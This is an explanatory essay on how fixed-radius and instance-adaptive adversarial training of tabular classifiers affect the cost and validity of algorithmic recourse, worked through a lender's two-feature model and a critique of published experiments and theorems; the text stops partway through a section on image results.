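# Adversarial training without a fixed perturbation radius, and what it does to the cost of recourse

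## Adversarial examples, recourse and the distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its decision. It comes from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify an object. Algorithmic recourse is for people who are denied something, such as a loan or a job, because of a model's decision. They should be able to find out what they could change to get a favourable decision, and the smaller the change, the better for them.

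Robustness and recourse both depend on the distance between an input and the point where the model's decision flips. A longer distance makes the model more robust, but it also makes it harder for a rejected person to change the decision. Standard adversarial training protects every training example out to the same fixed distance. Later methods let the distance vary between examples, and Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) claim in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* that this makes a model more robust with little effect on the cost of recourse for the people it rejects. The example of a lender and one rejected applicant introduces most of the terms and geometry needed to test this claim.

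### A lender and a rejected applicant

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of decisions. Most classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose a lender looks at two features, income and savings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and approves an application when the score

f(x) = 3 × income + 4 × savings − 4

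is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 0.40 and savings of 0.45 scores 1.2 + 1.8 − 4 = −1, so the lender rejects her. Real models use more features and usually have curved score functions, but theorists often begin with a straight-line approximation around a single applicant, and the linear case already contains most of the ideas.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one decision to the other. Here it is the line 3 × income + 4 × savings = 4. The applicant's distance from that line depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature.

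For a linear score, the shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary runs in the direction of the weights, (3, 4), and its length is the shortfall in the score divided by the length of the weight vector: 1/√(9 + 16) = 1/5 = 0.20. This step adds 0.12 to the applicant's income and 0.16 to her savings. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so she can raise both features by the same amount without adding to the distance. The weights therefore add up, and the nearest approval is 1/(3 + 4) = 1/7, or about 0.143, away. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the shortest route changes only savings, the feature with the larger weight, and has length 1/4 = 0.25. The applicant and the boundary are the same in all three cases, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

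The score also means little on its own. If the lender multiplied both weights and the constant by ten, her score would fall to −10, but every decision and distance would stay the same.

The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the decision boundary, measured in a stated norm. If our applicant would have defaulted, the rejection is correct and her ℓ2 margin is 0.20.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input for which the model makes the other decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates both with a woman whose loan application is rejected by a bank's model. The model would have accepted her if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual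 she might act on. She could also get the loan by claiming on the form that she owns two more pets than she does, which is an adversarial example because nothing about her has changed.

Recourse is a change that a person who was turned down can make to obtain the favourable decision. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, write the general problem as a search for the cheapest counterfactual x′ within a set A of actionable ones:

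minimise c(x, x′) over x′ in A, subject to the model approving x′

The set A excludes changes that nobody can reasonably ask for, such as a change of gender or race. The function c represents effort, which is hard to measure. Upadhyay and colleagues mention costs learned from users' pairwise comparisons of features, but researchers commonly use distance instead. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines recourse cost as the distance between the original input and the counterfactual.

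Distance is a crude stand-in for the cost of recourse. A step of 0.12 in income counts the same as a step of 0.12 in savings, though one may take years and the other a few months. Freiesleben adds that a woman who works her way up to the required salary may be five years older by then, and the model may reject her for her age.

### The attack and the training objective

To make a classifier robust, one first needs a way to find the inputs that break it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. The attacker fixes a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed. The attack then looks within that radius for the change that makes the model's loss, its measure of error against the correct label, as large as possible. Each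 round applies one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every feature by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss. If the point has left the permitted region, the projection Π moves it back, which in ℓ∞ means limiting each feature's total change to at most ε. PGD then repeats these steps from the new point.

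Suppose the same applicant would default, and PGD attacks the model with an ε of 0.15 in ℓ∞ and steps of 0.04. The correct decision is rejection, so the loss grows as her score rises, and the attack increases both features. Her score is −0.72 after one step, −0.44 after two and −0.16 after three. A fourth step would bring the total change in each feature to 0.16, but the projection limits it to 0.15. Her score is then +0.05, and the lender approves her. With an ε of 0.14, the attack would only have reached −0.02, because the boundary is 0.143 away. On a linear model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so a single step of size ε, as in the older fast gradient sign method, would have given the same result. In a neural network the gradient's direction can change from point to point, which is why PGD recomputes it at each step.

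An attack of this kind can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. A failed PGD attack is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the boundary lies beyond ε.

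Natural training fits the model's parameters θ to the data as they are. Fixed-radius adversarial training fits them to the worst version of the data that an attack can find within ε:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner maximisation is the attack, run separately on each of the N training examples. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice the two alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of examples, the training algorithm adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs with their original labels, and PGD attacks the adjusted model. Mądry and colleagues' best networks in 2017 had an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10 under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that robust networks needed considerably more capacity than networks that only had to classify clean images.

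Two features of this objective matter for a lender. It uses the same ε for every applicant, whether they narrowly missed approval or fell far short. It also keeps the label yᵢ for every point in the region around xᵢ, which assumes that nobody's true creditworthiness changes within that distance. The assumption is easy to defend for photographs, since one can choose ε so small that a viewer sees the same object. There is no such check for a table of incomes and savings, and Hardy and colleagues point out that the right radius for recourse has never been known.

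A robust model in this sense keeps its decision when the input changes, whereas a robust recommendation remains useful to the applicant when the lender later changes the model. Upadhyay and colleagues look for robust recommendations by taking the worst case over small shifts in the model's parameters. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) treats the search for such recommendations as a problem to solve for an already trained model, so a lender could have a robust model without robust recommendations, or the reverse.

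### Three ways of searching for recourse

You can work out by hand the smallest change that gets an applicant approved under the lender's two-feature model, but finding it for a neural network requires a search. The experiments on robustness and recourse mainly use three search methods, which differ in the information about the model they require and the distance they are designed to minimize.

*Growing Spheres* needs the least. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for someone who can put inputs to a classifier and see its answers but knows nothing of its workings or its training data. The cost they want to minimise is

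c(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + γ‖x − x′‖₀

where the second term counts the features that differ and γ sets the price of each. A count jumps from one whole number to the next, which makes the sum hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm deals with the terms in turn. It first scatters random points in a small ball around x. If some of them already get the other decision, it halves the radius until none do, so as not to overlook a nearer stretch of boundary. It then works outwards in thin shells, scattering fresh points in each, until one of them crosses, and it keeps the closest point that did. In the second stage it takes the feature with the smallest change, restores its original value, and asks the classifier again. It goes on in this way for as long as the decision stays flipped.

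Laugel and colleagues tried this two-stage method on a model that predicted whether a news article would pass 1,400 shares. They used 10,000 points per shell, and the explanation for one article listed changes to two of the 58 features. The second stage is a rough heuristic. For our applicant, the first stage would end near +0.12 in income and +0.16 in savings. Undoing the income change would give a score of −0.36, which is still a rejection, so the algorithm would stop with both changes, without testing whether she could raise savings alone by 0.25.

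*Score CounterFactual Explanations* (SCFE) is the name that later papers give to a method Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. It follows the model's gradient, so it needs access to that gradient. Hardy and colleagues write its objective as

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

with y′ the score one wants and d a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from x. The search starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′ by gradient descent, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough.

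In the linear example, with a target of zero and the squared ℓ2 distance for d, the applicant moves 0.167 at λ = 0.2 and her score is still −0.17. At λ = 1 she moves 0.192 and scores −0.04, and at λ = 10 she moves 0.199 and scores −0.004. As λ grows, the length of the move approaches the true distance of 0.20 but never reaches it, so an implementation needs a target slightly above the threshold to put her on the approved side.

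*C-CHVAE*, which Martin Pawelczyk, Klaus Broelemann and Gjergji Kasneci published in 2020, tries to return counterfactuals that resemble real people. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks fitted to the data. The encoder E compresses an applicant into a short code, and the decoder D rebuilds an applicant from a code. The space of codes is the latent space, and the search happens there:

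minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(D(E(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x)

The algorithm draws codes from a ball around the applicant's own code, decodes and classifies each one, and widens the ball until some decoded applicant gets the other decision. Protected features stay fixed. Because the decoder is trained on real records, its outputs tend to resemble them. If income and savings rise together among the lender's customers, they will mostly rise together in the suggestions too. However, ‖δ‖ measures distance between codes, so a small ‖δ‖ can correspond to a large change in euros.

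Any valid counterfactual these methods find is at least as far away as the nearest one, so the reported cost can overstate the minimum but never understate it. Attacks such as PGD can likewise overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but not underestimate it, because they can miss closer examples. Recourse costs for two models can therefore be compared only if the same method produced both, and even then one model's reported cost may be higher because the shape of its boundary makes it harder to search.

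### How far attacks and counterfactuals are the same thing

SCFE looks a good deal like an attack. Freiesleben writes down one optimisation problem that yields both kinds of object,

minimise d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des)

where y_des is the decision one is after and d′ measures how far the model's output is from it. An attacker and a loan adviser can run the same code.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) made the similarity precise in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* by pairing recourse methods with well-known attacks. On a linear model with weights w, the DeepFool attack moves an input by −(f(x)/‖w‖²)w. For our applicant, this is (1/25) × (3, 4) = (0.12, 0.16), the step we found at the start. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises distance plus c times a loss, takes the same step when c equals the shortfall divided by ‖w‖², which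 is 0.04 here.

SCFE converges to the same point as the weight on its score term grows. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a finite weight at which it coincides exactly with the two attacks, but the derivation in their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ (their λ multiplies the distance term). With the factor restored, the match holds only in the limit. C-CHVAE corresponds to the natural adversarial attack, which also searches a latent space. Their objectives are identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and no feature is protected.

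They then checked how similar the methods are on real data, including income records (the Adult dataset) and bail decisions (COMPAS). For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the recourse method and the attack were from the same family, either both gradient-based or both latent-space. On neural networks, it fell to between 0.63 and 0.74 when they were from different families.

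The highest figures should be discounted somewhat, because the natural attack and C-CHVAE used the same autoencoder in these tests. Pawelczyk and colleagues also let every feature change, which an honest recourse adviser would not do. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of search method can affect the outcome more than whether the result is called an attack or advice.

Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactuals are the same thing. Wachter and her co-authors called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, likewise hold that the two are formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to meaning, because a change to a salary explains something to a person while a change to scattered pixels does not.

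Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same class of object because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it becomes a 9 and is classified as one. He also draws a lesser distinction, which is that an adversarial example only needs to be close enough to the original input, while a counterfactual must be the closest input that flips the decision. He requires the closest because a more distant alternative can mislead. If it also happens to turn a female applicant into a male one, it makes gender look like a cause of the rejection when gender played no part. The recourse literature uses the word counterfactual more loosely, for whatever the search returns.

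I think there is less conflict here than the wording suggests.

Freiesleben is right about the definitions, but the algebra of Pawelczyk and colleagues still holds because none of these algorithms uses the true label. The search returns the same input whether or not the model classifies it correctly. Whether the classification is a mistake depends on whether the changed applicant would really repay, which can't be determined from distance.

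When the lender correctly rejects an applicant, her margin equals her lowest possible recourse cost, provided that both use the same norm and she can change every feature. For our applicant, both are 0.20 in ℓ2. If the lender retrains with a fixed radius of 0.30 and the training succeeds on her case, the boundary will be at least 0.30 from her, so her lowest possible recourse cost will also rise to at least 0.30. This is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' finding that adversarially robust models raise the cost of recourse.

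## Why a fixed radius makes recourse more expensive

Hardy and colleagues argue that fixed-radius training conflicts with low-cost recourse because "ε-robustness necessarily denies recourse with lower costs than ε." This claim holds under conditions that real training only partly meets, and it concerns the lowest possible cost rather than the average. Most of the evidence on average costs comes from experiments by Krishna and colleagues.

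### The floor under the cost of recourse

Suppose the model rejects every input within a distance ε of an applicant, and her recourse cost is the distance she has to move, in the same norm and over the same features. Every approved input is then more than ε away, so her recourse cost is at least ε. This holds whatever the shape of the model and however she searches for recourse.

Our applicant has an income of 0.40 and savings of 0.45. Under the original model, she can get approval by raising both by 0.143. If the lender retrains with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20 and the training succeeds on her case, the new model rejects everyone with an income between 0.20 and 0.60 and savings between 0.25 and 0.65, so she has to change at least one feature by more than 0.20 to get approval.

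Researchers often use one norm for the attack and another for the cost. Krishna and colleagues assume an ℓ∞ attack in their theory but measure recourse cost in ℓ2. The floor survives this mismatch, because the ℓ2 length of a change v is never smaller than its ℓ∞ length:

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²) ≥ √(largest vᵢ²) = ‖v‖∞

A change's ℓ2 length is at least its ℓ∞ length, so a change that leaves the protected ℓ∞ region has an ℓ2 length of more than ε. In practice the minimum ℓ2 length is often higher. For a linear score, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the ℓ∞ distance. With the lender's weights of 3 and 4 this factor is 7/5, so a radius of 0.20 would mean an ℓ2 cost of at least 0.28 if retraining kept the weights in proportion. With 20 equally weighted features the factor would be √20, or about 4.5. If the lender instead trains in ℓ2 and the applicant measures her cost in ℓ∞,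 the guaranteed minimum is only ε/√d, where d is the number of features.

The floor depends on which features the attack covers, as well as on the norm. Forbidding the applicant to change her age or gender only removes options, so it can't push her cost below the floor. But the floor can disappear if she can change a feature that the attack leaves out. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), which covers credit underwriting and fraud detection, excludes immutable and highly audited fields from the attack. If a lender leaves out savings because it verifies them, training protects the rejection only against changes in income. The applicant can't fake her savings, but she can save more, and this may still be a low-cost form of recourse.

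A floor also doesn't guarantee that recourse costs go up. If a lender looks only at income, defaulters earn at most 0.40, repayers earn at least 0.60, and ε is 0.10, then the only boundary that protects both groups is 0.50. The best-paid defaulter's recourse cost is then 0.10, which is double what it would be if natural training had put the boundary at 0.45, but less than the 0.18 it would be with a boundary at 0.58. So the floor raises the cost for anyone whose cost was below it, but its effect on the average depends on where natural training puts the boundary.

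### Where training falls short of ε

Now suppose one defaulter earns 0.45. Incomes between 0.50 and 0.55 are within 0.10 of both this defaulter and the worst-paid repayer. The model can give each income only one decision, so it can't protect both people. The same problem arises whenever two examples with different labels are less than 2ε apart. Training minimises the average loss, so it leaves some examples unprotected. We should expect such pairs to be common in credit data, because two people with nearly identical finances on paper can have different luck afterwards.

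Training also protects the correct label, which is not always the model's decision. If our applicant would have repaid, the attack searches for changes that make her rejection more confident, and training pushes the model towards approving her. The floor argument then doesn't apply to her directly, but a nearby defaulter can still give her a floor. If she is 0.05 away from a defaulter and the model rejects every input within 0.20 of him, every approved input is at least 0.15 away from her. Similarly, an applicant who was not in the training data and is at a distance r from a defaulter protected out to ε has a floor of ε − r, so the guarantee disappears once r reaches ε.

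Hardy and colleagues therefore claim the full floor only for an optimal classifier on its training examples. On test data, they found that fixed-radius training "often" kept the boundary more than ε away. The shortfall can be large, since even Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR10 network misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

### Experiments on credit, income and bail data

Krishna and colleagues measured how recourse changes as ε grows. They presented the work at a workshop in 2022 as *On the Impact of Adversarially Robust Models on Algorithmic Recourse* and published the full version in October 2024 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

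The experiments used three datasets. German Credit has 1,000 credit applicants, whom the model sorts into good and bad risks. Adult has 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, and the model predicts who would commit a violent crime if released. Logistic regression models and small neural networks were trained on each dataset with ε set to 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, where 0 is natural training.

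They then searched for recourse with SCFE, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and ROAR, which Upadhyay and colleagues designed to find robust recommendations. They measured cost as the average ℓ2 distance to the recommended counterfactual, and validity as the share of recommendations that produced the favourable decision.

Recourse cost more under the adversarially trained models than under the naturally trained ones, and the gap widened as ε grew. This held for both kinds of model and on all three datasets. The curves for C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres were more jagged than those for SCFE, and Krishna and colleagues attributed this to the randomness in the first two methods' searches. Giving the searches more iterations did not remove the trend. Making the networks deeper or wider, which they tried on Adult with an ε of 0.30, did not remove it either.

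Validity, by contrast, fell as ε grew, and on average reached zero for models with ε above 0.2. Krishna and colleagues measured this "under resource constraints", meaning each search had a limited budget. They also plotted the area around one person from the Adult data and found fewer valid counterfactuals there at ε = 0.25 than under natural training. They conclude that searching for recourse takes a lot of computation when the model is robust.

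Recourse may still exist when validity is zero, because a search with a fixed budget can stop before it reaches a boundary that has moved further away. But validity would also be zero if the model had begun to give nearly everyone the same decision, and then a larger budget would not help. Krishna and colleagues report that accuracy under attack improved as ε increased, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because an attack can't change a constant decision. Hardy and colleagues report that 76% of the people in Adult are in one class, so a model that always predicted that class would keep an accuracy of about 76% under any attack.

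The collapse in validity also makes the cost results harder to interpret, because Krishna and colleagues average cost over all recommendations, including the invalid ones. When ε is above 0.2, much of the measured cost may therefore come from recommendations that failed. I put more weight on the increase at smaller values of ε, where more of the recommendations worked.

They also report that, for SCFE on COMPAS, recommendations become less robust as the model becomes more robust. An applicant facing a robust model may therefore have to do more to get approval and still have a recommendation that is more easily invalidated.

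### What the theorems establish

Krishna and colleagues also give theoretical bounds, starting with the difference between the weights of a naturally trained linear model, w_NR, and an adversarially trained one, w_R. Their Lemma 1 is

‖w_NR − w_R‖₂ ≤ Δ, where Δ = nη(y‖x‖₂ + ε√d)

Here n is the number of training steps, η is the learning rate (the size of each step), x is a training example with label y (+1 or −1), and d is the number of features. The bound only makes sense if y stands for the label's absolute value, which is 1.

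The ε√d term comes from the attack. Against a linear model, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁ (1.05 in the earlier attack on our applicant). Adversarial training is therefore the same as natural training with the score shifted by ε‖w‖₁ in the harmful direction. The gradient of this shift has an entry of +ε or −ε for each feature, so its ℓ2 length is ε√d. Both models start from the same weights, and each step can move them apart by at most η(‖x‖₂ + ε√d). Summing this bound over n steps gives Δ.

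With our applicant as the training example, ‖x‖₂ is about 0.60. If the lender trains for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, nη is 1 and an ε of 0.15 gives Δ = 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. Setting ε to zero makes the two models identical, but Δ is still 0.60, so most of the bound in this example is unrelated to robustness.

Theorem 1 turns the difference in weights into a difference in the cost of SCFE recourse. In the form that Krishna and colleagues reach in their appendix, it is

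| ‖ζ_NR‖₂ − ‖ζ_R‖₂ | ≤ λ(2‖w_NR‖₂ + Δ) / (‖w_NR‖₂(‖w_NR‖₂ − Δ))

The vectors ζ_NR and ζ_R are the changes that SCFE recommends under the two models, so their lengths are the two recourse costs. SCFE weights distance by λ. Krishna and colleagues derive the right-hand side from the fact that the distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. They bound each length by λ/‖w‖₂ and add the two fractions. Lemma 1 puts ‖w_R‖₂ between ‖w_NR‖₂ − Δ and ‖w_NR‖₂ + Δ. They use the upper end in the numerator and the lower end in the denominator so that the bound covers the worst case.

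The difference between two costs can never exceed their sum, whichever cost is larger, so this argument can't show that robust models have the higher cost. The appendix makes this explicit by placing the difference between −B and +B, where B is the right-hand side. The main text gives only the upper limit on the natural cost minus the robust cost, which limits how much lower the cost of recourse could be under a robust model. For our applicant, with λ = 1, B is 0.52 and her SCFE cost under the natural model is 0.19. By the theorem, her cost under the robust model could be anywhere from zero to 0.71. When ε is zero, the two costs are equal, but B is still 0.48.

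The derivation also has gaps. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that SCFE's step on a linear model is mw/(λ + ‖w‖₂²), where m is the shortfall in the score. Krishna and colleagues cite this result but multiply it by an extra λ. The two versions agree at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 the correct step for our applicant is 0.199 long and the other is 0.020, a tenth as long. Their proof for neural networks omits the extra λ. The proof of Theorem 1 also drops m, which is valid only if m is at most 1 for both models. It also requires Δ to be smaller than ‖w_NR‖₂, but Δ grows with every training step, so long training can break that condition.

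Their other cost theorems have the same symmetric form. Theorem 2 covers very wide neural networks, which it approximates as linear in a fixed set of features. It limits the cost difference to 2/H in either direction, where H is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two models' gradients. Theorem 3 covers C-CHVAE and limits the cost difference to L(r_R + r_NR), where r_R and r_NR are the distances searched in the latent space and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. Krishna and colleagues found no violations when they compared their bounds with measured costs on Adult, but this is weak evidence because the bounds are so wide.

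Theorem 4 does give a direction, though for validity rather than cost. It states that if a certain condition holds, recourse is at least as likely to succeed under the natural linear model as under the robust one. But the proof starts from that conclusion and weakens it step by step until it reaches the condition. At best, this shows that the conclusion implies the condition, while the theorem needs the converse.

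The evidence that fixed-radius training raises the average cost of recourse and lowers validity comes only from the experiments. The floor argument independently supports the increase in cost, but only for people whose recourse used to cost less than ε and whom training succeeded in protecting.

### Choosing a radius for tabular data

The minimum cost of recourse rises with ε, so a lender who chooses a radius also sets that minimum. Suppose an income scale from 0 to 1 represents €0 to €200,000 a year. An ε of 0.05 then corresponds to €10,000, and an ε of 0.30 to €60,000. If the lender sets the top of the scale to the income of its highest-earning customer, and someone earning €2 million opens an account, an ε of 0.05 then corresponds to €100,000.

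Published radii offer little guidance. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* uses an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 because earlier work on tabular data used similar values. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples supplied alongside. It uses a radius of 0.5 for the attack and 0.3 for training the defence, on the grounds that an attacker's budget is usually at least as large as the defender's. Even a tenfold gap between two radii is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and how the features are scaled. For example, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 features changes each by only 0.05.

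People also can't check a changed row in a table by eye, as they can a photograph. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, gives the example of changing a person's employment status from employed to unemployed. This changes only one feature, the smallest number possible, but the record now describes someone in a very different position.

One alternative is to call a change imperceptible if the altered records still look statistically like the original data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) takes this approach and shows that the fast gradient sign method visibly distorts the distribution of the Adult data even though its changes stay within a size limit. This is a sensible way to catch clumsy attacks, but it doesn't give a value for ε. It also can't distinguish attacks from recourse, because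 a realistic recommendation should look like the data too.

Recent work therefore focuses more on which changes are possible. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, lists the kinds of constraint that tabular attacks should satisfy: some features can't change, values must be permissible, and related fields must be consistent. An attack that violates these constraints produces records that could not exist. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack on a network-traffic model put values as high as 247,739 into a field that holds a category code. The constrained version used only real categories, and in general the constraints added little computing time.

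These constraints make the protected region more realistic, but somebody still has to decide how far it extends. Measuring attack success at several radii doesn't necessarily help, because the results also depend on which attack is used. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that one iterative attack became less successful against a transformer model for tables when it was allowed larger changes. It attributes this to very large changes, which can make an example look more like its correct class. But a larger region contains every point of the smaller one, so the best possible attack can't get worse. The drop therefore reflects how that attack searches, and a lender who read it as robustness would think the model safer than it is.

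*CaFA* (2025) replaces a uniform radius with different costs for different features. Its attack follows rules that it mines automatically from the data, and it tries to change few features and to change them as little as possible. A lender could use this idea in training, so that ε measured effort rather than raw distance. But an attacker can type a higher income into a form with almost no effort, while an applicant may need years to earn it. A radius that is small when measured by the attacker's effort can therefore be very large when measured by the applicant's.

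Hardy and colleagues mention another option, weighting each feature by its importance, but object that importance is hard to know in advance and often depends on the explanation method. Their more basic objection is to using one radius for everyone. With a radius of 0.20, a model can protect both a defaulter and the nearest repayer if they are 0.50 apart, but no model can protect both if they are 0.15 apart.

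## Giving each training example its own radius

With separate radii, a model can protect both a defaulter and a repayer who are 0.15 apart. They could both have a radius of 0.07, or one could have 0.12 and the other 0.02, because the two radii only need to add up to less than the distance between them. The split affects recourse, because a defaulter with a radius of 0.12 has to change by more than 0.12 to get approval, while one with a radius of 0.02 may get it with a change of 0.03.

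Adaptive adversarial training covers methods that let the radius differ between examples. Researchers developed them on photographs, mostly to recover accuracy lost in fixed-radius training, and not with recourse in mind.

### Why one radius may suit no dataset

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that some images lie too close to another class for the usual radius, which for CIFAR10 is 8 in ℓ∞ on a colour scale of 0 to 255. They show a training image of a bird that has pictures of deer within this distance. A model that labelled the whole region "bird" would misclassify any such deer. But a clear picture of a deer still looks like a deer after a change of 16, so a radius larger than 8 could protect it better.

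Balaji and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) to this mismatch. They put the loss at up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR10 and up to 15 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their pictures show that overlaps exist, but not how common they are.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example with two groups of points, each at least 1.75 from the line that correctly separates them. Training with a radius of 1 recovers nearly the same line. With a radius of 4, no line can protect every point, so training leaves some unprotected and produces a much worse boundary.

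They also found that a large uniform radius can do harm even when the classes in the training data are far enough apart to allow it. They trained a network on CIFAR10 once with a radius of 0.01 and once with 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), then attacked both versions at 0.01. Both withstood the attack on more than 99% of the training images. On test images, the version trained with the smaller radius withstood it 69.8% of the time, and the other version 66.0%.

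### Instance-adaptive training

The method of Balaji and colleagues, instance-adaptive training (IAAT), changes one symbol in the adversarial training objective:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Each training example i has its own radius εᵢ. Ideally, εᵢ would be the largest radius within which there is no example of another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so IAAT estimates it from how well the current model withstands attacks.

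Training starts with a warm-up in which every example has the same radius. An untrained network's predictions are random, so most attacks on it succeed, and the individual radii would shrink rapidly if they could vary from the start. On CIFAR10, the warm-up uses a radius of 8 for 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the network.

After the warm-up, IAAT updates each example's radius once per epoch. Let m be the radius stored from the previous epoch and γ a fixed step:

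1. Run PGD with radius m + γ. If the model still predicts the correct label, the candidate radius is m + γ.
2. Otherwise, run PGD with radius m. If the model withstands this attack, the candidate is m.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is m − γ.
4. Store (1 − β)m + β × candidate as the new radius, where β is a smoothing constant.

PGD then attacks the example at its new radius, and the model trains on the result. If the model already misclassifies the original example, it trains on that example unchanged, so a repayer whom the model wrongly rejects effectively has a radius of zero until the model learns to approve her.

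IAAT changes the radius by adding or subtracting γ, although Hardy and colleagues describe it as rising or falling "by a constant factor", which sounds like multiplication. A multiplicative rule would make large radii grow faster than small ones and could never move a radius away from zero. Balaji and colleagues also give a shorter description in their main text, which includes only an increase after a failed attack and a decrease after a successful one. The middle option and the smoothing appear in their pseudocode.

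On CIFAR10 they set γ to 1.9 and β to 0.1, so a radius can change by at most 0.19 per epoch. Suppose one image is so clear that no attack on it ever succeeds, while another has the decision boundary at a distance of 5. If the boundary stays where it is and both images leave the warm-up with a stored radius of 8, their radii develop as follows:

| Epochs after warm-up | Easy image | Borderline image |
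|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 8.95 | 7.05 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 6.10 |
| 16 | 11.04 | 4.96 |
| 100 | 27.00 | 4.96 |

The borderline image's radius stops at 4.96 because an attack at that radius fails while an attack at 6.86 succeeds. If the radius had started from zero, it would have stopped at 3.23, because the next attack, at 5.13, would have crossed the boundary. The final radius therefore depends partly on the starting radius.

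In real training the boundary also moves. Every perturbed example pushes it outwards, and if no other example pushes it back, the next attack fails and the radius grows again. The model and the other examples help determine where the boundary settles, so εᵢ is not a fixed property of the image. Letting radii vary doesn't necessarily make them smaller. In Balaji and colleagues' experiment, the average radius levelled off at about 11, above the usual 8.

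### What IAAT gained and lost on images in 2019

On CIFAR10, IAAT raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 83.2% under fixed-radius training to 87.3%. Accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack with a radius of 8 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On a larger network, IAAT raised accuracy under the same attack from 44.8% to 46.5%, but lowered it from 62.8% to 58.2% against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. Balaji and colleagues report the larger network's clean accuracy with IAAT as 91.3% in their main comparison and 90.7% in two other tables, compared with 86.9% for fixed-radius training.

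On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, ResNet-18 gained 8.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.8 under attack.

The ImageNet experiments show more clearly what IAAT gives up. The fixed-radius model trained at 16, and the attacks tried to push each image into a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for an attacker than causing any error at all. Accuracy for a network called ResNet-50, in per cent, was:

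| Training | No attack | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 75.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed radius of 16 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
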